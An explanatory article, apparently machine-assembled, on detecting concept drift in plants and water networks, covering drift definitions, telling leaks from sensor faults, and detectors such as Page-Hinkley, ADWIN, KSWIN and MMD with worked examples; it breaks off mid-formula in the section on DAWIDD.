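# Concept drift in industrial and infrastructure systems: detecting changes in data and explaining them to operators

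## What concept drift is in a plant or supply network

Concept drift, or drift for short, is a change over time in the distribution that generates a system's data. The term comes from machine learning, where most methods assume that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. In a factory, a water network or a power grid, that assumption eventually fails. Demand changes with the seasons, machines wear, sensors age, pipes crack, and engineers rebuild parts of the system. Each of these can alter the readings that reach a control room, and operators may not be able to tell from the readings alone which of them happened.

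### Sensors, control rooms and operators

Operational technology is the hardware and software that measures and controls physical equipment. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the control loop as its basic unit. A sensor measures a physical property such as pressure and sends the value to a controller. The controller uses that value and a target to calculate a correction, then sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor. These loops repeat every few milliseconds or every few minutes.

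A monitoring system is software that checks a plant's or network's data and reports changes that may need action. Typically, a person analyses the values, rather than the system driving actuators directly from sensor readings. Companies with equipment spread over a wide area, such as water mains, pipelines and power lines, use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems, which carry field readings to a control centre and display them there. The operator supervises the plant or network from those displays and decides whether to send a crew, change a setting, call maintenance or wait. The readings arrive one after another with no fixed end, and computer scientists call such a sequence a data stream.

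### One water district, four changes

British water companies divide their networks into metered districts of roughly 300 to 5,000 properties. Ideally, each has a single metered inlet and a pressure meter at a critical point, usually the highest, according to *Optimal Locations of Pressure Meters for Burst Detection* (2008). A hypothetical district of this kind has 2,000 homes, a pump at the inlet, a valve on one of the mains and six pressure sensors. Each sensor delivers a reading every 15 minutes, which *Identifying Sampling Interval for Event Detection in Water Distribution Networks* (2011) described as general, if unofficial, practice. Each sensor therefore produces 96 readings a day, or 672 a week.

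Operators normally have limited data about their networks. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer, 2024) uses L-Town, a simulated benchmark network that resembles part of the old town of Limassol in Cyprus. The area studied has 661 junctions but only 29 pressure sensors. Real utilities also rarely know how much water each household is using at a given moment, because smart meters cost money and raise privacy concerns, so operators have pressure readings but must guess at demand.

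Water pressure in the district falls when demand rises, because more water moving through the same pipes loses more pressure to friction. Pressure dips at breakfast, recovers overnight and follows a different curve at weekends.

- A hot summer arrives. People water their gardens, pressure sags at all six sensors, and in autumn it comes back.
- A developer connects 150 new homes at the far end. Pressure there drops, mostly in the mornings and evenings, and stays lower for good.
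- Sensor 4 ages. Its readings slip a little each month while the water pressure at that spot stays where it was.
- A pipe cracks near sensor 2, and water escapes around the clock.

Utilities have long handled the last case by measuring the flow into the district between 2 and 4 am, when consumption is typically lowest. The California Water Boards list this technique for quantifying leakage. Leaks are harder to see in pressure curves. *Localizing Anomalies in Critical Infrastructure using Model-Based Drift Explanations* (Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) plots the curves for a small leak in L-Town and marks the moment it began, but a reader still cannot see the leak.

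The same study models how such events affect the data. The pressure at a junction depends on the pressures there and at neighbouring junctions a moment earlier, and on how much water leaves the network at that point. The sensor's reading depends on the pressure and on the sensor's condition. A leak enters the model as extra demand, so its effects spread through the pipes, while a failing sensor changes only its own reading. Awkwardly for the example, the cracked pipe and the new housing estate both enter the equations as extra water leaving the network.

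### Two definitions that agree

Write $X$ for a reading and $T$ for the time at which the sensor took it. Let $D_t$ be the distribution of readings at time $t$; for any range of pressures, it gives the probability that a reading taken at $t$ falls within that range. The obvious definition is that drift exists when $D_t \neq D_s$ for some pair of times $t$ and $s$. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, tighten it. They add a distribution $P_T$ over the times of observation, draw two times $T$ and $S$ from it, and require that

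$$P(D_T \neq D_S) > 0.$$

The tighter definition rules out differences that no reading could ever show, such as a four-second pressure surge that always falls between two 15-minute readings. It also makes drift a property of the process behind the data. Under the obvious definition, sampling the same source over the same period at two different rates could lead to different conclusions about whether there was drift.

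The second definition looks quite different: drift exists when the data $X$ and the time $T$ are statistically dependent. Independence would mean that for every time window $W$ and every set of readings $A$,

$$P(T \in W, X \in A) = P(T \in W)\,P(X \in A).$$

A small table of invented counts shows why the definitions agree. The counts cover two weeks at sensor 2, one before the leak starts and one after, and "low" means below some fixed pressure. We assume the proportions are exact probabilities.

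| | Week 1, before the leak | Week 2, after the leak | Both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 168 | 336 | 504 |
| Normal pressure | 504 | 336 | 840 |
| All readings | 672 | 672 | 1,344 |

Low readings make up 25% of the week 1 column and 50% of the week 2 column. The distributions differ, so there is drift by the first definition. Across the whole table, 37.5% of readings are low and half come from week 2. If time and pressure were independent, 18.75% of all readings, or 252, would be low readings from week 2. The actual count is 336, so time and pressure are dependent, and there is drift by the second definition too.

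This holds for any numbers in the table. A cell's share of the total, divided by its column's share, is the proportion within that week. Under independence, a cell's share is its row's share times its column's share, so the division leaves the row's share, which is the same for every week, and there is no drift. Conversely, if every week has the same proportion, each cell's share is its column's share times that proportion, which is independence. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2019) proves the general result for continuous time and for readings from many sensors at once.

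Under the second definition, drift means that the values of some readings give information about when they were taken. A reading picked at random from the 1,344 has a one-half chance of coming from week 2, but if the reading is low, the chance rises to two thirds. Without drift, the chance would stay at one half whatever the reading's value.

Under a strict reading of either definition, though, the district drifts every day, because pressures at 3 am and 7 am follow different distributions. Vaquet and colleagues avoided this in their leak study by comparing whole weeks, so that each window contains the same nights, breakfasts and weekends. The table above does the same. Comparing weeks does not remove the yearly cycle, however. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Žliobaitė (2010) does not count periodic seasonality as drift unless its timing is uncertain. By her definition, the breakfast dip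 would not be drift, but a summer peak that might begin in May or in July would be.

A second difficulty, harder to resolve by definition, is that the theory treats readings as independent draws, but the pressure at 7:15 usually resembles the pressure at 7:00. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) separates dependence on time from dependence on past readings and discusses why drift is harder to define when both are present. An operator therefore gets less evidence from 672 such readings than from 672 independent ones, and can mistake slow random variation for drift.

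### Kinds of drift

Suppose the water company trains a model to predict the reading at sensor 4, $Y$, from the readings at the other five sensors, $X$. Virtual drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, $D_t(X)$. Real drift is a change in the relation between inputs and output, $D_t(Y \mid X)$, which means that $Y$ still depends on time even when $X$ is known. The hot summer mainly causes virtual drift, since it lowers all the pressures while the pipes behave as before. The ageing of sensor 4 causes real drift, because the sensor now gives a lower reading for the same inputs.

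Virtual drift can still make a model's predictions worse. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), a study of additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), points out that a model trained on a narrow range of operating conditions may predict badly outside it, even when the underlying relation has stayed the same. An engineer who sees only the size of the error might not be able to tell whether the process has changed or the model is operating outside the range where it predicts well.

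Terminology varies. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026), on industrial process models that fail after a change in conditions or an equipment changeover, uses "data drift" for a change in the inputs and "concept drift" for a change in the relation between the inputs and the target $Y$. Žliobaitė dropped the distinction, arguing that it was not essential in practice. It seems to matter in industrial use, though, because checking for a change in that relation requires the true value of $Y$, which can be expensive to obtain, whereas the inputs are collected anyway. Still, the broad sense of drift, which covers both changes, suits a monitoring system that may have no $Y$ at all.

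Researchers also sort drift by how it unfolds in time:

- In abrupt drift the distribution changes at a single moment, as when a technician closes the valve on the main.
- In incremental drift it changes smoothly, as with the slow decline of sensor 4.
- In gradual drift the old and new distributions both occur for a while and the new one becomes more frequent. A factory that switches suppliers may process mostly old material at first, then a mixture, then only the new. Žliobaitė notes that the first few readings from the new source are easy to mistake for noise.
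- In recurring drift an earlier distribution comes back, as when a production line returns to last year's product.

The labels describe the data and do little to identify the cause. A leak may begin suddenly with a burst or grow gradually from a hairline crack, and a housing estate also fills up gradually, over months. Patterns can also overlap. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026), which covers quality prediction in sintering (heating fine ore to fuse it into lumps), reports that existing online models have difficulty following slow long-term change and sudden disturbances at the same time.

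### Two reasons to look for drift

People look for drift either to keep a predictive model accurate or to learn that the physical system has changed. Keeping models accurate is the older purpose. Žliobaitė credits the term "concept drift" to Schlimmer and Granger, who presented the adaptive learning algorithm STAGGER in 1986. Her 2010 overview is almost entirely about how a learner should adapt: which old data to keep, how to weight them, and when to retrain. For this purpose, a change in the world matters because it raises the model's error.

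The purpose of monitoring is to detect and understand the change itself. In their 2023 survey, Hinder and colleagues describe the task as giving a human operator or an automated system the information needed to keep the plant running properly. Besides whether and when drift occurred, the operator may need to know how severe it is, which part of the data it affects and what happened. The source could be the process, its environment or the sensors, and the response depends on which it is, since a worn sensor, for example, is no reason to dig up a road.

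*Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) treats leak detection as drift detection. The same alarm signals a possible leak and triggers the system to retrain its autoencoder (a neural network that compresses and reconstructs readings) on more recent data. Both responses are reasonable, but if the company retrains the model and never repairs the pipe, the new model fits a leaking network, and the leak no longer stands out. After the housing estate opens, by contrast, retraining is probably all that is needed.

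The same overlap arises with a digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical system that sensor data keep up to date. *DiTEC* (Degeler, Hadadian and colleagues, 2025) presents one built for the water network of the Dutch region of Oosterbeek. The paper notes that a leak, changed consumption or a worn-out valve can make a hydraulic simulation less accurate or invalidate it. A gap between the simulation and the sensor data shows that the simulation's configuration is wrong, but there is no straightforward way to work out the right one from those data.

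### Where learned models are in use

Figures on adoption are patchy. Rapp, Capener and Sowby (2023), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, surveyed 49 large US water utilities and found that 12 of them (24%) had used some form of AI. The survey is now old, and "some form of AI" is a broad category. In November 2025, Northumbrian Water in north-east England began a six-month trial of acoustic sensors on pipe fittings, with software that analyses the recordings for the sound of escaping water. Crews then investigated and made repairs. The company estimates that this saved nearly 6.4 million litres a day, as reported in Ya Libnan's *AI is helping save millions of liters of water every day* (2026), though other networks may do better or worse.

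The best overview of AI in industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies from several countries. It sorts established and potential uses by level of the plant. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or balance loads. One level up, in the supervisory systems that operators watch, models detect early signs of equipment trouble. Across a whole site, models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions. Large language models appear mostly in the business networks above these levels.

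Researchers also aim to build models that take part in control. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, find that machine learning is used in digital twins to replace slow simulations, turn sensor feedback into usable information, and speed up decisions or make them directly. However, they cite an earlier review in which fewer than 10% of digital-twin studies demonstrated any feedback from the virtual copy to the physical system.

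In official guidance, CISA and its partners list "AI Model Drift" among the risks for operational technology. They explain that models may lose accuracy when they receive data unlike their training data, and that changes to a production process can cause this. The consequences they name include reduced productivity, safety and system availability.

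## When a change in the data is critical

An operator who receives a drift alarm knows that the data have changed, but not whether to act. That depends on what kind of event caused the change.

- An isolated anomaly is a brief deviation, such as a few implausible readings or a short stretch of steel rolled too thick. The readings soon return to normal, so it is too short to count as drift.
- An equipment fault is a defect in a machine, pipe or other component. Equipment usually runs in a healthy state at first and then stays in one fault state until maintenance or shutdown, according to *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026). In the data, a fault therefore tends to appear as a lasting change.
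- A sensor fault is a defect in the instrument. Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks*, model four forms: the readings become much noisier, drop to zero when the power fails, shift in proportion to the true value, or climb until they reach a maximum.
- Deliberate manipulation means that somebody alters the readings so that they no longer describe the plant. It has no characteristic pattern and can resemble any other event on this list, or normal operation.
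- A healthy change is a lasting change that comes from normal operation, such as a new product or season. It can be as large and abrupt as a fault.

Software can also lose, repeat or zero readings on their way to the control room. In *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, Klymenko (2026) treats this as a separate cause because it needs a different response. Someone has to repair the data connection, and the sensor and the plant may both be fine.

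The duration of a change distinguishes isolated anomalies from other events but does little to distinguish faults from healthy changes. Researchers also use "anomaly" in different ways. *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* treats a blockage as an anomaly and a background leak as drift, while Vaquet and colleagues call both leaks and broken sensors anomalies.

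### Changes across the network and changes at one sensor

Vaquet and colleagues divide abnormal events into those that alter the whole network's behaviour, such as a leak, and those that alter a single measurement, such as a broken sensor. The effect of a leak fades with distance. In their model, $C$ measures how strongly a difference in pressures carries over from one time step to the next, and $k$ is the largest number of neighbours that any junction has. The long-run effect at a junction $d$ pipes from the leak stays below a fixed multiple of

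$$(C(k+1))^d,$$

which shrinks exponentially with distance as long as $C(k+1) < 1$. Several sensors should therefore respond to a leak, the nearest ones most strongly.

Counting the sensors that respond is a simple way to tell a leak from a sensor fault. Melnikov, Dorofieiev and colleagues (2025), in *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies*, simulated leaks of different sizes in the L-Town benchmark network. Leaks of 1.6 cubic metres an hour or more almost always pushed several sensors out of their normal range. If the readings as a whole look abnormal but only one sensor is out of range, a sensor fault is more likely. In one comparison, a small error at a single sensor and a leak in the adjacent pipe produced similar overall alarm scores, but the leak's effect was spread across nearby sensors instead of concentrated at one.

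The test is less reliable for small leaks. At 1.2 cubic metres an hour, the most likely outcome was that no sensor left its range. A leak of about that size right beside a sensor could plausibly push only that sensor out of range and be mistaken for a sensor fault, at least until other sensors also leave their ranges.

Even when the test works, it reveals where a change comes from and not whether it is harmful. The example district has healthy and unhealthy cases of both kinds:

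| | Readings change at one sensor | Readings change across the network |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy change | A technician recalibrates sensor 4 | A developer connects 150 homes |
| Fault | Sensor 4 loses accuracy with age | A pipe cracks near sensor 2 |

Studies that report high accuracy often leave out cases where nothing is wrong. Artelt and colleagues trained a classifier to tell leaks from sensor faults, and on simulated L-Town data it recognised 98% of leaks and 95% of sensor faults. The test contained only 35 leak scenarios. The classifier can also recognise only the types of event in its training data, so it would have to classify the housing estate as either a leak or a sensor fault.

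### Hard cases for the definition

A change is critical when it requires action because it threatens the plant or makes a model unsafe to rely on. This depends on the consequences, so the size of the change in the data is not enough to determine whether it is critical.

When a steel mill switches to a thinner product, forces, currents and speeds all change, and a drift detector will probably fire even though nothing is wrong with the mill. The change becomes critical only if somebody relies on a model that fails on the thinner steel. In that case the model needs attention, but the mill can keep running. Even large shifts do not always harm models. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, describes four datasets, including credit defaults and hospital readmissions, on which accuracy fell by less than the study's threshold for harm, about 4.8 percentage points. Five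 standard shift detectors still scored at least 0.9 at separating the old data from the new, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Recalibrating a sensor improves the data but can make a model less accurate. Sensor 4 has been reading low for a year, and when the technician corrects it, the readings jump. A model that learned from the low readings now makes larger errors. Raeiszadeh, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments*, list the periodic replacement and updating of sensors among the ordinary causes of drift in factories, and warn that such drift can degrade detection models. Because a change that is healthy for the network may be critical for the model, an operator needs to know whether anything is at risk and, if so, what.

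Tiny leaks pose the reverse problem. *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the pressure changes that would have been caused by 194 leaks from a Chinese utility's 2025 repair register. The median leak lost 0.106 litres a second, or about 9,000 litres a day. Its largest effect at any sensor was about 0.002 metres of pressure (often measured as the height of a column of water), against assumed measurement noise of 0.15 metres. The utility evidently thought these leaks worth repairing, yet most of them would have been invisible in the pressure data. Whether a leak of this size "threatens the plant" is debatable. It wastes water and may let contaminants in, but it can wait longer than a burst main. The definition only classes a change as critical or not, so an operating company has to set the degrees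 of urgency it needs itself.

The last case concerns model accuracy. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) recommends alarms that distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, and it defines harm by the model's performance. This is a sensible rule for maintaining a model, but it can miss damage to the plant. For example, the water company's model predicts sensor 4 from the other five sensors. If a leak opens just inside the district's inlet, all six pressures fall together, much as they do on a day of high demand, so the model may still predict sensor 4 well despite the leak.

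Something similar happened in the L-Town benchmark, where Melnikov and colleagues had no leak-free period long enough to train on. Their training data for the largest area therefore included two existing leaks. The resulting detector performed well, finding all seven sudden leaks that began in that area the following year, but it treated the two existing leaks as normal even though they remained in the network.

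### The argument that data alone are not enough

These cases suggest a general argument, which has three premises:

1. The monitoring system receives readings and no other information about their cause.
2. Some harmful event and some healthy event produce readings with exactly the same distribution.
3. A rule that uses only the readings gives the same answers, equally often, whenever the readings have the same distribution.

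It follows that no such rule can separate those two events better than chance.

The claim that different causes can produce identical readings carries most of the weight, and Klymenko proves it for a single sensor. Write the reading at time $t$ as

$$y_t = x_t + b_t + n_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the true value, $b_t$ the sensor's error and $n_t$ random noise. At some moment the readings rise by an amount $a$. Either the true value rose by $a$ or the sensor's error did, and in both cases the new reading is $x_t + b_t + a + n_t$. An engineer who raises the pump pressure and a sensor that starts to read high thus leave the same trace. The same reasoning covers slow change, as long as the true value could plausibly move at that speed, so a gradual trend in the process looks just like a sensor losing accuracy.

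More sensors do not remove the problem entirely. Suppose a new factory draws one litre a second around the clock, and compare it with a leak of the same size at the same junction. Pressures and flows would be almost identical throughout the network, even with perfect instruments everywhere. (A real leak runs slightly faster when the pressure is higher, but that difference is probably too small to use.)

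The same argument appears in machine learning. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of the labels "cat" and "dog" swapping meanings while the pictures stay the same, a change that nobody could detect from the pictures. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method of estimating a model's accuracy works for every kind of shift, because the same new inputs can be consistent with two explanations that imply different error rates, and choosing between them requires an assumption.

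The argument seems sound, but it applies only to pairs of events that produce matching readings, and many pairs do not. In Klymenko's simulations, a rule using one sensor found the right cause for at least 99% of detected cases of sudden extra noise, stuck values, repeated segments and other faults with a distinctive pattern. For slow sensor drift, where his proof implies the rule should fail, it identified the instrument as the cause in only 2 of 207 detected cases.

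Adding a little information from outside the readings changes the result considerably. One such addition is a limit on how fast the process can change. The simulated tank's level can change by at most 0.075 centimetres a second, so a jump of several centimetres in one second must come from the instrument. With this limit, the rule correctly attributed at least 97% of sudden sensor errors once they reached five times the noise level. At twice the noise level, it correctly attributed 24% for the tank and 12% for a heated vessel. With a second instrument that measures the rate of change directly, the rule traced 198 of 213 detected sensor drifts to the sensor.

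The second instrument adds data, but it helps only because the engineer knows that it measures the process and does not share the first sensor's error. The rule also performed worse when Klymenko inserted the same kinds of event into recordings from a real water-circulation rig, without a second instrument. The share of events detected fell from 96% to 81%, the share of those attributed correctly fell from 91% to 85%, and false alarms rose from 0.22 to 3.6 an hour. One reason was that the real signals sometimes changed faster than the assumed limit.

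### The cold-rolling study

*Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem in a simulated cold-rolling mill. Such a mill thins steel strip by passing it between pairs of rolls, and each pair belongs to a unit called a stand. The simulator, developed with a Polish steel factory, modelled a four-stand mill and produced 10,000 samples covering four products and one bearing failure on stand 2. The first 8,000 samples were of the main product. Then came 500 samples each of Product 2, Product 2 with the bearing failure, Product 3 and Product 4, in that order.

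The researchers trained four standard anomaly detectors only on the main product, so all of them tended to flag the new products as well as the failure. A plant that makes rare products faces the same situation.

Their own method detects changes in the distribution by measuring the difference between old and new data and applying the Page-Hinkley test, a standard change detector. The true changes came at samples 8000, 8500, 9000 and 9500, and the method detected them at 8010, 8550, 9042 and 9515. It did not identify which of these changes was the failure.

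The researchers adapted a classifier of abnormal samples to each new period and calculated Shapley values for its predictions. Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs. Each input's value is a weighted average of how much the prediction changes when that input is added to every possible combination of the others. A factory expert had named electric current and torque as the main signs of bearing wear. During the failure, the typical Shapley values for current and torque on stand 2 dropped clearly below their level for the healthy products. That shift would give an operator a reason to inspect stand 2.

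The evidence is thin, though, because the study contains only one simulated failure and reports consulting only one expert, who confirmed the results. When the researchers applied the Page-Hinkley test directly to the Shapley values, it detected the changes on stand 2 but also flagged the torque on stands 3 and 4, probably falsely. They also acknowledge that gradual changes remain difficult.

Another weakness is that the method needs a small batch of samples from each new period, already labelled as normal or abnormal. About 77% of samples in the failure period were abnormal, compared with 6% to 13% for the products, so anyone who had labelled the first 50 samples would probably have noticed the failure without Shapley values.

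### Physical models, schedules and records

When sensor readings alone cannot show whether a change is critical, operators need other information. Of the possible sources, physical models have had the most demanding tests. Mu and colleagues use a hydraulic simulation to compare a leak with other explanations: unusual demand across a zone, a faulty sensor, a wrongly set valve, or nothing that needs action. The software simulates the explanations that involve the water, treats a faulty sensor as a deviation confined to a few instruments, and compares each prediction with the actual readings. It penalises explanations with more adjustable parameters, because a leak whose size and location can both be adjusted will fit almost any readings. On a simulated network, the system flagged 1 of 250 events that were not leaks for a repair crew, down from 50 without the comparison.

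This is a large improvement, but the simulation represents unusual demand as a change across a whole zone, so a single new customer at one junction would look much more like a leak. A physical model also cannot recover information that the sensors never captured. For the 194 real repairs, the system recommended digging in only five cases and chose the right district in three. Even with a hypothetical gauge at every junction and readings averaged over five nights, only 17 of those leaks would have stood out clearly from the noise. Mu and colleagues simulated the pressures in this test too, and they describe a trial on live data as the decisive next step.

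A production schedule shows what the plant was supposed to be doing, which might have been enough to identify the failure in the cold-rolling data. The changes at samples 8000, 9000 and 9500 each coincide with a new product, while the change at 8500 happens in the middle of Product 2. A rule that raised an alarm whenever the data changed but the product did not would have singled out the failure. However, it would miss a bearing that failed just as the mill switched products.

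Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, tested a related idea on data from two physical test facilities that pump mixtures of fluids, where experimenters had deliberately introduced faults. Their method separates the settings that operators choose, such as the inflow of air and water, from measurements of how the equipment responds. It adapts to new settings and looks for faults only in the response. For one subtle fault, a diverted flow, it scored 0.69 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises as more faults are caught and falls with false alarms. Two other adaptation methods scored 0.51, and a model without adaptation scored 0.11.

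The gains were uneven. For a blocked air line, the method's F1 was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for the best alternative, but a measure of how well it ranks faulty readings above healthy ones fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61. So much of the improvement in F1 probably came from a better alarm threshold. Settings and faults can also interact, since a damaged part may behave differently under a heavier load. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* warns that removing the effects of operating conditions from the data can distort signs of a fault.

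Maintenance and customer records are the easiest source to consult and the least tested. A log entry for the recalibration would explain the jump at sensor 4, and a new customer account would explain the factory's litre a second, which no hydraulic model could reliably distinguish from a leak. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues advise experts to check for recent bearing replacements and renovations before deciding, but do not measure how much this helps. Records can be late, incomplete or wrong, and if somebody has manipulated the readings, the records are useful only if that person could not alter them too. Even a correct record can mislead, because it explains one change without ruling out another. For example, the technician who recalibrated sensor 4 may have left a valve half closed on the same visit.

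## How drift is detected and how reliable detectors are

A drift detector is an algorithm that signals that drift has occurred and usually indicates when. Detection comes before any check of schedules or maintenance logs, because without an alarm nobody knows there is a change to investigate. Most detectors either track a predictive model's errors or compare the distribution of recent readings with that of older ones.

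### Watching errors or comparing distributions

A detector that monitors prediction errors needs a model's predictions and the true values to compare them with. Many of these detectors work like the control charts that factories use to monitor product quality. RDDM, for example, stores the model's lowest error rate so far, $p_{\min}$, and its standard deviation, $s_{\min}$. It issues a warning when the current error rate plus its own standard deviation reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$, and an alarm when the sum reaches $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$. The alarm is easy to interpret in practice because it means the model has become less accurate.

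*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes the strengths and weaknesses of two types of detector. Detectors that monitor a model's errors need true values, can react to random fluctuations, and may miss changes that don't affect the model's accuracy. Detectors that compare distributions need no true values and can find changes that have not yet affected the model, but they may need a lot of data and are more prone to false alarms.

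Hinder and colleagues argue against relying on a model's error at all when monitoring a plant, because error and drift are only loosely related. A crude model's error may not reflect a real change in the plant. The error can also rise for an unimportant reason, such as more readings coming from busy hours, which are harder to predict.

Needing true values is less of a problem when the model predicts another sensor's reading. If the water company predicts sensor 4 from the other five sensors, the true value arrives with the next reading. A steel plant that predicts the chemistry of its product has to wait hours or days for the true value from a laboratory.

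### Four steps from readings to an alarm

Hinder and colleagues break the work of a detector into four steps, which the water district can illustrate:

1. Choose the data. The detector might take the latest week of pressures and the week before it. The older window, called the reference, can stay fixed, grow as readings arrive, or slide forward with the newer one.
2. Describe the data. The description can be an average, a histogram, a table of similarities between readings, or a trained model.
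3. Compute a difference between the descriptions.
4. Test the difference. A difference of 0.1 means little until the engineer knows how often one that large would arise by chance. Many detectors therefore calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no drift.

No detector is guaranteed to find every drift from a fixed amount of data. A test needs about four times as many readings to detect a change in the average that is half as large. Designers therefore usually set a limit on false alarms and accept that the detector will miss some small changes.

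### Page-Hinkley and the choice of reference

The Page-Hinkley test adds up small deviations until the total is too large to ignore. Let $x_t$ be the reading at time $t$, $\mu_0$ the reference level, $\delta$ a tolerance and $\lambda$ the alarm threshold. To detect a fall in pressure, start with $S_0 = 0$ and update the sum after each reading:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \mu_0 - x_t - \delta).$$

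The detector raises an alarm when $S_t > \lambda$. The tolerance keeps small deviations from accumulating, and the maximum resets the sum to zero whenever normal readings have cancelled it out.

Suppose the reference at sensor 2 is 50.0 metres, the tolerance is 0.1 and the threshold is 3. A pipe cracks, and the readings fall to 49.4 metres and stay there. Each reading adds 50.0 − 49.4 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the sum. After six readings the sum is 3.0, which does not exceed the threshold. The seventh takes it to 3.5 and triggers the alarm, 1 hour 45 minutes after the last normal reading.

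Doubling the threshold to 6 would delay the alarm to the thirteenth reading, after 3 hours 15 minutes, but a short dip in pressure would be less likely to set it off. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) describes this as the central trade-off in setting a threshold, because a lower one detects drift faster but causes more frequent false alarms.

The example uses a fixed reference. Many detectors use a moving one, which adapts to the seasons but can also adapt to a fault. Suppose sensor 4 loses 0.01 metres a day while the true pressure stays the same, and the reference is the average of the past seven days. That average equals the sensor's reading from about three and a half days ago, so it is only 0.035 metres above the current reading. Once the tolerance is subtracted, each new reading contributes −0.065, so the sum stays at zero. After a year, the sensor reads 3.65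 metres too low and the detector has not raised an alarm.

With a fixed reference, the error would exceed the tolerance after 10 days and trigger the alarm about two and a half days later. However, a fixed reference would also trigger an alarm for the summer peak in demand. An operating company could run a moving reference for sudden faults alongside a fixed one for slow faults, and have an engineer approve any change to the fixed reference.

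### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses the length of its window from the data. Its input is a series of values between 0 and 1, such as a 1 for each large prediction error and a 0 for each small one. After each new value, it considers ways of splitting the window into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$. If the two averages, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, differ too much at some split, it signals drift and drops old data. The condition is

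$$|\mu_0 - \mu_1| > \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1},$$

where $n = n_0 + n_1$ and $\delta$ is now a small number that limits the risk of a false alarm.

ADWIN can also monitor pressure readings directly if each is coded as 1 when pressure is low and 0 otherwise. With $\delta = 0.01$ and one day of data (96 readings) on each side of the split, the share of low readings has to change by 34 percentage points to trigger an alarm. With a week on each side, 14 points are enough. The leak in the earlier table raised the share of low readings at sensor 2 by 25 points, from 25% to 50%, so ADWIN would need more than one day of data on each side to detect it, and a week would be ample.

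### Tests that compare two windows

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares all the values in two windows, not just their averages. For any pressure $x$, let $F_{\text{old}}(x)$ be the share of readings below $x$ in the older window and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ the share in the newer one. The test uses the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{old}}(x)|.$$

KSWIN, a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for data streams, signals drift when $D > \sqrt{-\ln(\alpha)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of readings in each window and $\alpha$ is the significance level. For two one-week windows and $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is 0.083. In the table, the share of readings below the "low" mark rose by 0.25, so $D$ is at least 0.25 and the test signals drift.

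The test handles one sensor at a time, so it cannot find a change that affects only the relation between sensors. If two pressures used to rise and fall together and now vary independently, each may keep the same distribution.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the readings of all sensors at once. It requires a similarity function $k$, which is 1 for two identical sets of readings and approaches 0 as they become more different. For an old window with readings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a new one with readings $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the usual estimate is

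$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each window, and the last is twice the average similarity between the two windows. Without drift, readings from different weeks are about as similar as readings from the same week, so the terms nearly cancel. They don't cancel completely because the first two terms also compare each reading with itself. If $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between two independent readings, the expected result without drift is $2(1 - \bar{k})/n$, which can be noticeable in small windows.

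The right threshold for MMD depends on the dataset, and the detector can set it with a permutation test. It shuffles the readings between the two windows many times and recalculates MMD after each shuffle. If the original value is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, the detector signals drift at the 1% level.

Another approach, D3, labels readings as "old" or "new" and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier beats guessing on readings it was not trained on, the old and new distributions must differ. D3 normally uses a linear classifier, which limits the kinds of change it can find.

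### Testing for dependence on time

By the second definition of drift, a detector can test directly whether the data depend on time. DAWIDD does this with a measure called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For a window of $n$ readings, one table, $K_X$, holds the similarity in value between every pair of readings. Another, $K_T$, holds the similarity between their times. The statistic is

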